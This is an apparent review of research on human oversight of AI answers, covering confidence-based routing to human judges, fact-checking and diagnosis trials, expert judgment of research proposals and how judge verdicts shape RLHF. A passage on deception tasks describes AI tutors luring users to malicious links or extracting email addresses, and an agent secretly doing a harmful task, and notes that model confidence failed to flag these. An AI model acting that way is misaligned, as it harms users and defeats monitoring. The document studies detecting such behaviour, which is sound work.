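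Low confidence doesn't always mean that an answer is likely to be wrong. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed the 40 answers in which a model had the least confidence when extracting data from clinical-trial documents. They confirmed 35 of them, so a reviewer in that position could correct five errors but could also change 35 right answers to wrong ones.

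### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues found a clear gain from routing. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict of the rest. The judge's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict.

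The human judges were 475 people from Prolific, who could search the web but saw nothing from the AI. Each sentence received about 5.5 human judgments on average. The accuracies were as follows:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing to people without AI help | 89.3% |
| Routing to people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

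Having people without AI help judge the sentences the AI was unsure about was 1.6 points more accurate than using the AI alone (p = 0.012). The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences, which is 14.6% of the set. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. This 10.8-point difference on 14.6% of the set accounts for the overall gain, which is about 30 more correct verdicts.

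Sending only the doubtful sentences to people left more than half of the AI's errors unchecked. The AI made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other errors, about 125, were in verdicts that the AI gave with more confidence. Even if people had judged every doubtful sentence correctly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### Evidence without a verdict

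Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided people into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group got no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. For three of the groups, the accuracy of individual people on the 280 doubtful sentences was as follows:

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
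|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.)

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on it too much. They did best when it was right, but much worse than people without help when it was wrong. Those who saw only search results and quotations did better than people without help when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

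A likely reason is that readers could draw the right conclusion from the quotations even when the AI had not, since software had checked that each one came word for word from the search results. In those cases, adding the AI's reasoning also gave readers an argument for the wrong conclusion. Such cases were common, as the AI was wrong on about 40% of the doubtful sentences. A display that works well across a whole dataset can therefore fail on the answers that a router sends to people.

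The table also shows why it helped to send people only the doubtful sentences. People who saw the evidence corrected 64% of the AI's errors and spoiled 20.7% of its right answers. At those rates, checking improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences but 87.7% of all sentences. People might spoil fewer right answers on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that people who judged every sentence did not beat the AI even with its help.

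Other kinds of help made little difference. People who saw only the search results, without the selected quotations, scored 68.7%. People who saw the AI argue for both verdicts scored 64.9%, the lowest of any group, although this was not significantly worse than having no help. They had about twice as much to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. In a separate test, a bonus for high accuracy did not stop people from relying too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. People in every assisted group took longer per sentence than people without help.

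Of the nine kinds of help, only evidence without a verdict significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five, so the finding needed repeating.

### Why the benefit disappeared

The 91.3% score came from a later round in which people saw the evidence and several of them judged each sentence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, 24 points better than the AI. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% for routing without AI help came from the first round. The two-point difference between these scores therefore combines the effects of the evidence and of practice.

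A third round helps separate them. People from the same pool, now more experienced, judged all 1,918 sentences with or without help. Individuals without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. Sending the doubtful sentences to them scored 90.3%, and sending those sentences to people with the evidence scored 90.5%. On the doubtful sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

Practice may explain much of the earlier gain. In the round that produced the 91.3%, individual people with the evidence were right on 75.1% of the doubtful sentences. In the third round, experienced people without any help were right on 74.1%. They had probably learned to find useful sources themselves, which left less for the AI to contribute.

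The AI's verdicts could still mislead people. In the third round, people who saw its full output, including its verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on the doubtful sentences, significantly worse than people without help (p = 0.004). As people improve, they gain less from the AI's correct verdicts and can lose more from its wrong ones.

The benefit of routing doubtful answers to people was more robust than the benefit of the evidence. When experienced people checked those answers without AI help, routing scored 2.6 points higher than the AI alone.

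### Choosing the threshold on the test data

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences they used for scoring. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting it. Choosing the best of many thresholds tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of the best score may be due to luck. The p-value of 0.012 does not account for this selection.

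Two results suggest that luck does not explain the whole gain. Routing also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds below 74%. And when the researchers collected new human judgments in the third round, the 62% threshold still gave 90.3%, compared with 90.4% for the best threshold in that round. But the third round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so it doesn't test how well the threshold would work on new sentences.

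### A broader test with a stronger model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 40% of its 1,586 questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, then scoring the results on the other 952. The questions came from eight sources and covered factual search, reading comprehension, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and the detection of deceptive AI behavior.

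GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer and averaged the confidence of the attempts that gave it. For the human answer, they used a majority vote of three people, who could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rules scored 69.3%. The best rules got four more questions right than GPT-5-mini, out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain this small. A test at the usual significance level has a 5% chance of a positive result even when there is no effect, so the study could hardly distinguish this gain from none. Xu and colleagues had planned for at least 1,500 questions, based on the larger effect that Jain and colleagues found.

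People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router, one that always picked a correct answer when either side had one, would have scored about 78%. The overall scores imply that people were wrong and GPT-5-mini right on about 28% of questions. For every question on which people could correct the model, there were about three on which they would replace a right answer with a wrong one, so a router had to be very selective about which questions it sent to people.

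### When confidence is no guide

On many of the tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted its errors. It was right on only 37.7% of the 122 test questions in its low-confidence group. But the people's majority vote was right on only 35.2% of them, so sending them all to people would have lowered the overall score.

On the deception tasks, the model's confidence gave no indication of whether its answers were right. For these tasks, the model read records of an AI assistant at work and decided whether the assistant had behaved suspiciously. In some records, an AI tutor tried to get a student to click a suspicious link. In others, an AI agent completed an ordinary office task while secretly carrying out a harmful one.

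Xu and colleagues measured how useful confidence is with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best measure of confidence scored 0.81 on 191 low-confidence questions from all the tasks. On the 306 deception questions, every measure they tried scored close to 0.50.

Good calibration alone does not let people pick out a model's wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was right on about 77% of the deception questions. If it had stated 77% confidence on every one, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

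A better signal might have helped on these tasks because people and the model often made different mistakes. In the tutoring conversations, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as attempts to get a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources.

### Two ways to help with doubtful questions

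Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the low-confidence questions. In one, people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those (p = 0.006) and by 5.3 points on the ones it had answered wrongly (p = 0.21). When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Overall, they corrected 24.6% of its errors and replaced 39.1% of its right answers with wrong ones. At those rates, they could beat the model on these questions only because it was right less than 38.6% of the time.

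The other method split each question into subtasks. GPT-5-mini wrote about nine per question, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People had to answer the subtasks where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the results into a final answer.

The protocol worked best on questions that required looking up several facts. On the 20 factual-search questions in the low-confidence group, it scored 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the model. It also raised reading comprehension scores from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone also scored 62.5%, and people answered almost none of the subtasks. On graduate-level science, it got one of 12 questions right, compared with six for people working alone.

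On the deception tasks, splitting the question failed every time, because the subtasks left out what people needed to judge. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question about this conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, none of which covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

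Neither method improved on routing to people without the model's help. Routing scored 69.3% at best when people saw the two answers and 69.2% when they worked on subtasks.

Shi and colleagues tested revised versions of both methods and found a similar problem. They showed people three possible answers in random order, without the model's confidence, to make the model's top answer less obvious. On questions that the model, Claude Sonnet, had answered wrongly, people with this help scored 20.6% and people without it scored 36.7%. The researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to these groups at random, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

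### What separates the two results

The two studies compare as follows. "Doubtful" means the 280 routed sentences in the first study and the 122 low-confidence test questions in the second:

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Model on doubtful answers | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on doubtful answers | 71.3% | 35.2% |
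| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Data for choosing the threshold | Same as for scoring | Separate |

The most important difference between the two studies is that people beat the model on the doubtful sentences in the fact-checking study but did slightly worse than it on the doubtful answers in the other, which had a much wider range of tasks. In both studies, the model was about 30 points less accurate on the doubtful answers than overall.

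The results agree better when we compare similar tasks. In the study by Xu and colleagues, routing raised accuracy on the factual-search questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain that Jain and colleagues found. That gain was only three of 180 questions, which is weak evidence by itself, but routing gained only four questions across all the tasks. People can often look up a fact that the model got wrong, but a web search may not help them with a puzzle or a problem in organic chemistry.

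Using separate data to set the threshold may also have reduced the gain in the second study, but it cannot explain why people did worse than the model on the doubtful questions.

### Would more evenly matched people be enough?

A large accuracy gap between people and the model makes routing difficult, but closing the gap may not be enough to make routing work. Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions and scenarios relevant to AI safety on which people and models were about equally accurate. A vote of three people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a router that always chose correctly between them would have scored 78.0%.

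Actual routers achieved almost none of this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, model and type of human help. For each combination, they took the routing rule that scored best on the test data, which should have exaggerated the gain. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of people or the model, whichever was better.

To show complementarity, people and the model together must be more accurate than either alone. When people are more accurate than the model, this is a stricter test than beating the model alone.

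In this study, the models' stated confidence was somewhat informative about whether their answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Deciding which answers to send to people also requires estimating whether people are likely to be right. Agreement among the people was a weaker guide to that, with an AUROC of 0.64.

The researchers also had another AI model read each question and decide, based on its subject, who should answer it. The model followed written rules based on patterns that Xu and colleagues had found, such as sending people questions they could answer with a web search. On average, this method scored about one point below the AI alone. It raised scores on a set of tests for detecting lies by AI models and lowered them on questions about different cultures. Rules that describe where people did well on one set of tasks may not work on another.

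### Asking a second model

If people check only the answers a model is unsure of, they will miss its confident errors. If the model gives the same wrong answer in 50 out of 50 samples, for example, that answer will look safe. A second model may give a different answer, which would be a reason to send the question to people.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning from one another and from those of other models. Suppose a model always gives the same answer, so the similarity among its answers is 1, but their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4. The cross-model disagreement is the difference, 0.6. The paper adds this to the variation among the model's own answers to measure total uncertainty.

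They tested five small models from different companies on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summarization. For a fair comparison, one method used two answers from each of the five models and the other used ten answers from a single model. The combined measure better separated right answers from wrong ones. It was especially useful where repeated sampling fails. Among the 5% of answers on which individual models were most consistent, models disagreed with each other significantly more on the wrong ones than on the right ones. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer.

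Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a cheaper method in which the second model doesn't write an answer. It reads the first model's answer, and the researchers calculate how unlikely it finds each token, which is a word or part of a word. For an answer with *T* tokens, to which the second model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>T</sub>, the score is

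exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*<sub>T</sub>)/*T*).

For a one-token answer, the score is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model gives that answer. A probability of 50% gives a score of 2, and a probability of 1% gives a score of 100. In one example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model gave that year a low probability, so the score correctly marked the answer as doubtful.

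On MMLU, a set of exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. It did much worse when the two models had the same gaps in knowledge. With one pair of models on trivia questions, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

The method that uses less computing power may not be the best one for human oversight. Gorbett and Jana also had the second model answer each question and checked whether the two answers matched. This check was about as informative as the other method on MMLU and much more informative on school mathematics, where its AUROC was 0.90 compared with 0.62. Writing a second answer takes more computing power, but that probably costs little compared with having several people review a question.

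In many of these tests, someone with access to both models could skip routing and just accept the second model's answers. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in every pair, and often much more so. In one of the most successful pairs, the first model scored 56% on MMLU and the second 72%. To oversee the strongest available model, people would have to use a second model that is weaker or about equally good. Some pairs of similar accuracy worked well on MMLU, but the researchers did not test a weaker second model.

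A second model may also miss many of the errors that people would catch. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Results from Hamidieh and colleagues and from Gorbett and Jana show that disagreement between models can still reveal likely errors, so it can help decide which answers people should check. But neither group sent those answers to human judges, so their results don't show whether people would correct more of them than they spoiled.

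## How do the task and the evaluator's expertise change the result?

Sending a model's doubtful answers to people helped a little on fact-checking and hardly at all across a wider mix of questions. The result also depended on the task in a much larger set of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) sorted the 370 results in the preprint of their meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, by the kind of work.

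In their overall result, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23. Since *g* is measured in standard deviations, this is a loss of 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The common unit lets researchers pool accuracy rates, forecasting errors and quality ratings, but they can't work back from it to a correction rate or a spoiling rate.

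The average is a poor guide to any particular task. Almost all of the variation between results (98%) reflected real differences between the experiments, with chance accounting for the rest. Two of those differences mattered a great deal:

| | *g* compared with the better of person or AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
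| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce something open-ended. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the published paper, gives spotting deepfakes and diagnosing medical cases as examples of decision tasks, and summarizing social media posts as an example of a creation task. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to show that people and AI gained anything by working together on them. But the difference in results between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

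Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments set in advance which parts the person and the AI would each do. Their average *g* was 0.22, but this was not significantly different from zero.

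Most oversight protocols end in a decision, so the losses on decision tasks are more relevant to them than the possible gains on creation tasks. Listing the flaws in a program is closer to creation, and people working with CriticGPT struck a better balance between real and invented flaws than CriticGPT did alone.

### Who is better at the task

Combining people with AI usually beat either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Part of this pattern comes from comparing the combination with whichever did better alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A person who is better than the AI can match the higher score by ignoring its advice, but a person who is worse has to accept all of the advice to match it. Someone who mostly trusts their own judgment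 will therefore do well in this comparison if they are better than the AI and badly if they are worse.

But that doesn't explain how people using an AI scored higher than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. Their example comes from one study that used the same interface for the fake hotel reviews and the bird photographs. People using an AI that was 73% accurate scored 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds.

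A rough calculation, which assumes that the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, supports their explanation. People alone were right on 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds, so at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room to beat the AI. People's final scores imply that they settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly on the birds but only about 60% on the reviews, where siding with the AI every time would have settled 69% correctly.

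In the meta-analysis, neither the type of participant nor showing the AI's explanations or confidence made a significant difference. If relative skill matters most, we should learn little from a job title, because a specialist using an AI that is better than specialists is in much the same position as a layperson using an AI that is better than laypeople.

The latest of these experiments appeared in June 2023, and most of the AI systems they used are now badly outdated. AI is now stronger than people at many tasks where people used to be stronger. If people still use advice in the same way, the average result today would be worse than −0.23. But people can now question a model and ask it to try again, which few of the older systems allowed.

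### Practice and feedback

Julian Berger and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the average is so low because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback, and none varied the feedback to measure its effect.

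The researchers compared results with and without feedback. The figures are again *g* compared with the better of person or AI, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to +0.34) |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to +0.48) |

Across all results, the evidence that feedback matters is weak, favoring an effect by only 2.4 to 1. It is much stronger, at 21 to 1, where the AI also explained its answers. A plausible reason is that explanations can make wrong answers more convincing, while feedback helps people learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for those results still includes zero. The studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in unrecorded ways, although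 the pattern held in the same direction when the researchers accounted for each factor that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined.

In the three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals to learn from. This moves them closer to deferring to the AI, which can at best match its performance. To outperform the AI, they have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

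Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer. A hospital can compare a diagnosis with later test results, but nobody can give feedback like this on questions beyond human ability. Judges could first practice on questions with known answers, which would help if the model makes similar mistakes on both kinds of question. Even then, they might need a lot of practice, since the participants in Anthropic's 2022 experiment hardly improved over 100 questions despite seeing the correct answer after each one.

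### Doctors with GPT-4

Experts are the most likely to be more skilled than the model they check. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave a random half of them access to GPT-4. All 50 could use their normal medical references.

The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. These cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group an answer came from.

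The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The estimated benefit to doctors of having GPT-4 was two points, with an interval from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain.

The trial doesn't establish that the doctors rejected good advice, despite the gap between 76% and 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 by trial and error, while the doctors had to write their own, and 29 of the 50 used chatbots less than once a month. A doctor who simply copied GPT-4's answers might have scored well below 92%. GPT-4's score also comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases, so its estimated lead over doctors without it ranges from 2 to 30 points.

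The scoring may have favored GPT-4 as well. Doctors spent about nine minutes on each case and earned points for writing out evidence, which a chatbot can do in seconds. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that nobody tested why the doctors fell short. They may have prompted GPT-4 badly, held on to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them.

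GPT-4 was more helpful for decisions about treatment and further tests. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. This result shows that doctors with AI can beat unaided doctors, which is an easier standard than beating the AI alone.

### A better way to use the same advice

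In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to close the gap by changing how doctors worked with the model. They tested 70 doctors with the same six cases and scoring. The doctors pasted each case into a customized version of GPT-4, so they no longer needed to know how to prompt it.

One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using their normal references, and then pasted in their answers along with the case. The AI gave its own analysis, compared it with theirs and commented on the differences, and the doctors could then revise their answers. The average scores were as follows:

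| | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first and then revised | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90%.)

The AI's score comes from 30 of the analyses it gave to doctors in the group that saw them first. It is a better measure of deference than the 92% in the earlier trial because doctors actually received the advice being scored. Neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's, although 30 analyses are too few to detect a gap of a few points. With a better way of using the AI, doctors came close to its score but did not pass it.

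The researchers also compared how the doctors who answered first scored before and after seeing the AI's analysis. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The rises totaled 102 points and the falls 13, so the doctors who changed their answers mostly improved them.

These figures show how often the AI corrected the doctors. Measuring how often the doctors corrected the AI would require scoring the AI's analysis of each case, then checking which of its mistakes the doctors fixed and which of its good suggestions they rejected. The overall scores only suggest that any mistakes the doctors fixed did not outweigh the good suggestions they rejected. The sleep specialists who looked for individual arousals with an AI had a similar result.

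The order also seems to have mattered. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who answered first. Those who answered first may have been reluctant to change their answers.

However, they may have received worse advice. The AI had instructions to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis. A safer design would get the AI's opinion before showing it the doctor's, so that the doctor's mistakes could not affect the AI's opinion.

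### How much expertise is enough?

Expertise helps a judge do better than trusting the AI model only if it helps them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A simple calculation from signal detection theory shows how well they must do this.

Suppose that a judge feels some level of suspicion about every answer. Among right answers, suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among wrong answers, it follows the same curve shifted up by *d*, so a larger *d* means a more skilled judge. The questions have two options, and the judge rejects every answer whose suspicion is above a threshold *t*. The spoiling rate and the correction rate are then

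*s* = 1 − Φ(*t*) and *c* = 1 − Φ(*t* − *d*),

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. For a model with accuracy *a*, the best threshold is

*t* = *d*/2 + ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))/*d*.

The threshold rises with the model's accuracy, so a judge should require stronger evidence to reject a better model's answer. The table shows the highest accuracy that judges of different skill could reach. Skill is given as AUROC, which here is the percent chance that a judge finds a random wrong answer more suspicious than a random right one.

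| Judge's skill | With a 75% model | With a 90% model | With a 99% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% (*d* = 1) | 77.7% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 92% (*d* = 2) | 87.3% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| 98% (*d* = 3) | 94.5% | 96.6% | 99.4% |

A judge with 76% skill can add nearly three points to a 75% model but almost nothing to a 90% model. By the same measure, the people who judged used-car prices had only about 60% skill.

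Even these small gains assume that the judge sets the threshold for rejecting answers perfectly. If the model is 90% accurate, a judge with 92% skill should reject only about 6% of its answers. If the same judge were warier and wrongly rejected 10% of the right answers, they would catch 76% of the wrong ones, but their final accuracy would be 88.6%, below the model's 90%.

A judge's skill also depends on which model they are checking. A doctor may easily spot a weak model's mistakes but miss a strong model's, because the strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to see. In the table, the judge would then move up a row as the model moves to the right.

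### Choosing between research proposals

In August 2026, experts were still clearly better than AI models at the difficult task of choosing between two proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the correct answers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly on 60% of the pairs. Human researchers scored an estimated 77%.

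To build the test, Baig and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final test kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate human performance, they compared it with the scores of the two researchers who had discussed the same question separately.

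Fable 5 reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. About 19 times out of 20, someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's best result was barely better than chance. The other models were not clearly better than guessing. The 92 pairs used only 50 different proposals, so the results are less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

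Some of the models' failures had little to do with research. Changing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A better setup might therefore close part of the gap.

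A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to show their ability. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. In another comment, a reader asked whether several copies of a model would do better if they could debate the proposals, as the researchers had.

Nobody in this experiment saw a model's choice before making their own, so the experiment did not test oversight directly. But if researchers' preferences match the correct answers 77% of the time and the model's match them 60% of the time, a researcher could do better by ignoring the model than by deferring to it. The person is better than the model at this task, unlike in the diagnosis trials.

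### When experts decide what is correct

A TASTE score measures agreement with a researcher. Nobody carried out both proposed projects to see which produced the more useful result, and the researchers often disagreed about which was better. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals for the same question matched 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Strongly confident preferences after discussion matched 68% of the time.

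Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can easily fix. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments might eventually settle these. A further 21% came from different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count, which is partly a question of values.

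Suppose that every pair does have a truly better proposal and that the expert labels identify it with probability *q*. If a judge identifies it with probability *p*, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels, the two agree with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If two equally skilled researchers agree 77% of the time, each of them is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would also score 87%, because the other 13% of the labels are wrong. Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it was really right about 64% of the time.

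But experts' mistakes are probably related, because they learn from the same papers and from one another. Suppose the labels are right only 75% of the time and researchers make many of those labels' mistakes themselves. The researchers could still agree with the labels 77% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree only 75% of the time and appear slightly worse than the researchers.

The medical trials have a milder version of this problem. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a predefined answer. Graders used their own medical judgment to score the other diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps. Their close agreement shows that they applied similar standards, but they could still have shared a mistaken view of what a good answer contains.

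Sandwiching experiments can use expert answers as the answer key because the experts are better than the model. Once a model is better than the experts, some of its right answers will count as errors. A judge who changes one of those answers to match the experts will appear to have corrected the model but will have made its answer wrong. Researchers can avoid this by using questions that can be settled without expert opinion, for example by a computer-checked proof or an experiment.

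### Checking the answer and knowing something extra

People can sometimes beat a model that outperforms them when they work alone, if they can check its answers easily. The readers in Anthropic's 2022 experiment did worse than the model on their own, but they could search a story to see whether a quotation was real. The lay judges of law, surgery and Lojban could search the web, but finding a relevant page was not enough for them to judge whether it settled the question.

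AI systems also benefit from checking. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which is a different part of research judgment. Each model worked on eight open-ended AI research problems. It planned experiments, a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results, and the model then planned the next experiments.

Human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding for the model because Sherburn recruited 24 experts and used the best human attempt on each problem.

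AI was ahead on *TasteVal* but behind on TASTE. This may be because the model in *TasteVal* could learn from its experiments, while the model in TASTE had to predict from written proposals alone which project experts would prefer. However, the tests also used different models and tasks. Whatever the reason, experts' lead at choosing between proposals doesn't extend to research judgment in general.

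Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. So the models' lead at designing experiments does not mean they can do all of a researcher's work, either.

A person can also improve on a stronger model by knowing something it doesn't. The diagnosis trials could not measure this advantage because the doctors and the AI read the same written cases. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had already selected and summarized the information in those cases. In a clinic, a doctor also has to interview the patient, decide what to examine and understand the circumstances of the patient's treatment.

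Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, and half of its errors happen because the record leaves out something the doctor knows. A doctor who corrects only those errors raises accuracy to 95%, even if the model is better at diagnosis when both have the same facts. If the doctor adds the missing facts to the record, the model may correct those errors itself. The doctor then contributes the information, and accepting the model's new answer may work as well as overruling the old one.

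## What if the model is rewarded for convincing the judge?

In every experiment so far, the judge's verdict left the model unchanged. But developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. When an AI model does the rating, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Training on a judge's verdicts can be useful or harmful whether the judge does better or worse than plain deference.

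### What a model learns from being believed

During training, a model typically writes several answers to the same question, and training reinforces the ones that get a higher reward than the others. A judge who accepts everything gives every answer the same reward, so the model never learns to prefer true answers.

Suppose instead that the judge accepts some answers and rejects others, and that each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. Right answers then earn 1 − *s* on average, where *s* is the spoiling rate, and wrong answers earn 1 − *c*, where *c* is the correction rate. The advantage of being right is

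(1 − *s*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *s*.

Right answers get more reward on average whenever the judge rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. This condition is much easier to meet than being more accurate than a good model. A judge who corrects 40% of wrong answers and changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones is less accurate than a 90% accurate model. But in training, the same judge gives an average reward of 0.9 for a right answer and 0.6 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's accuracy.
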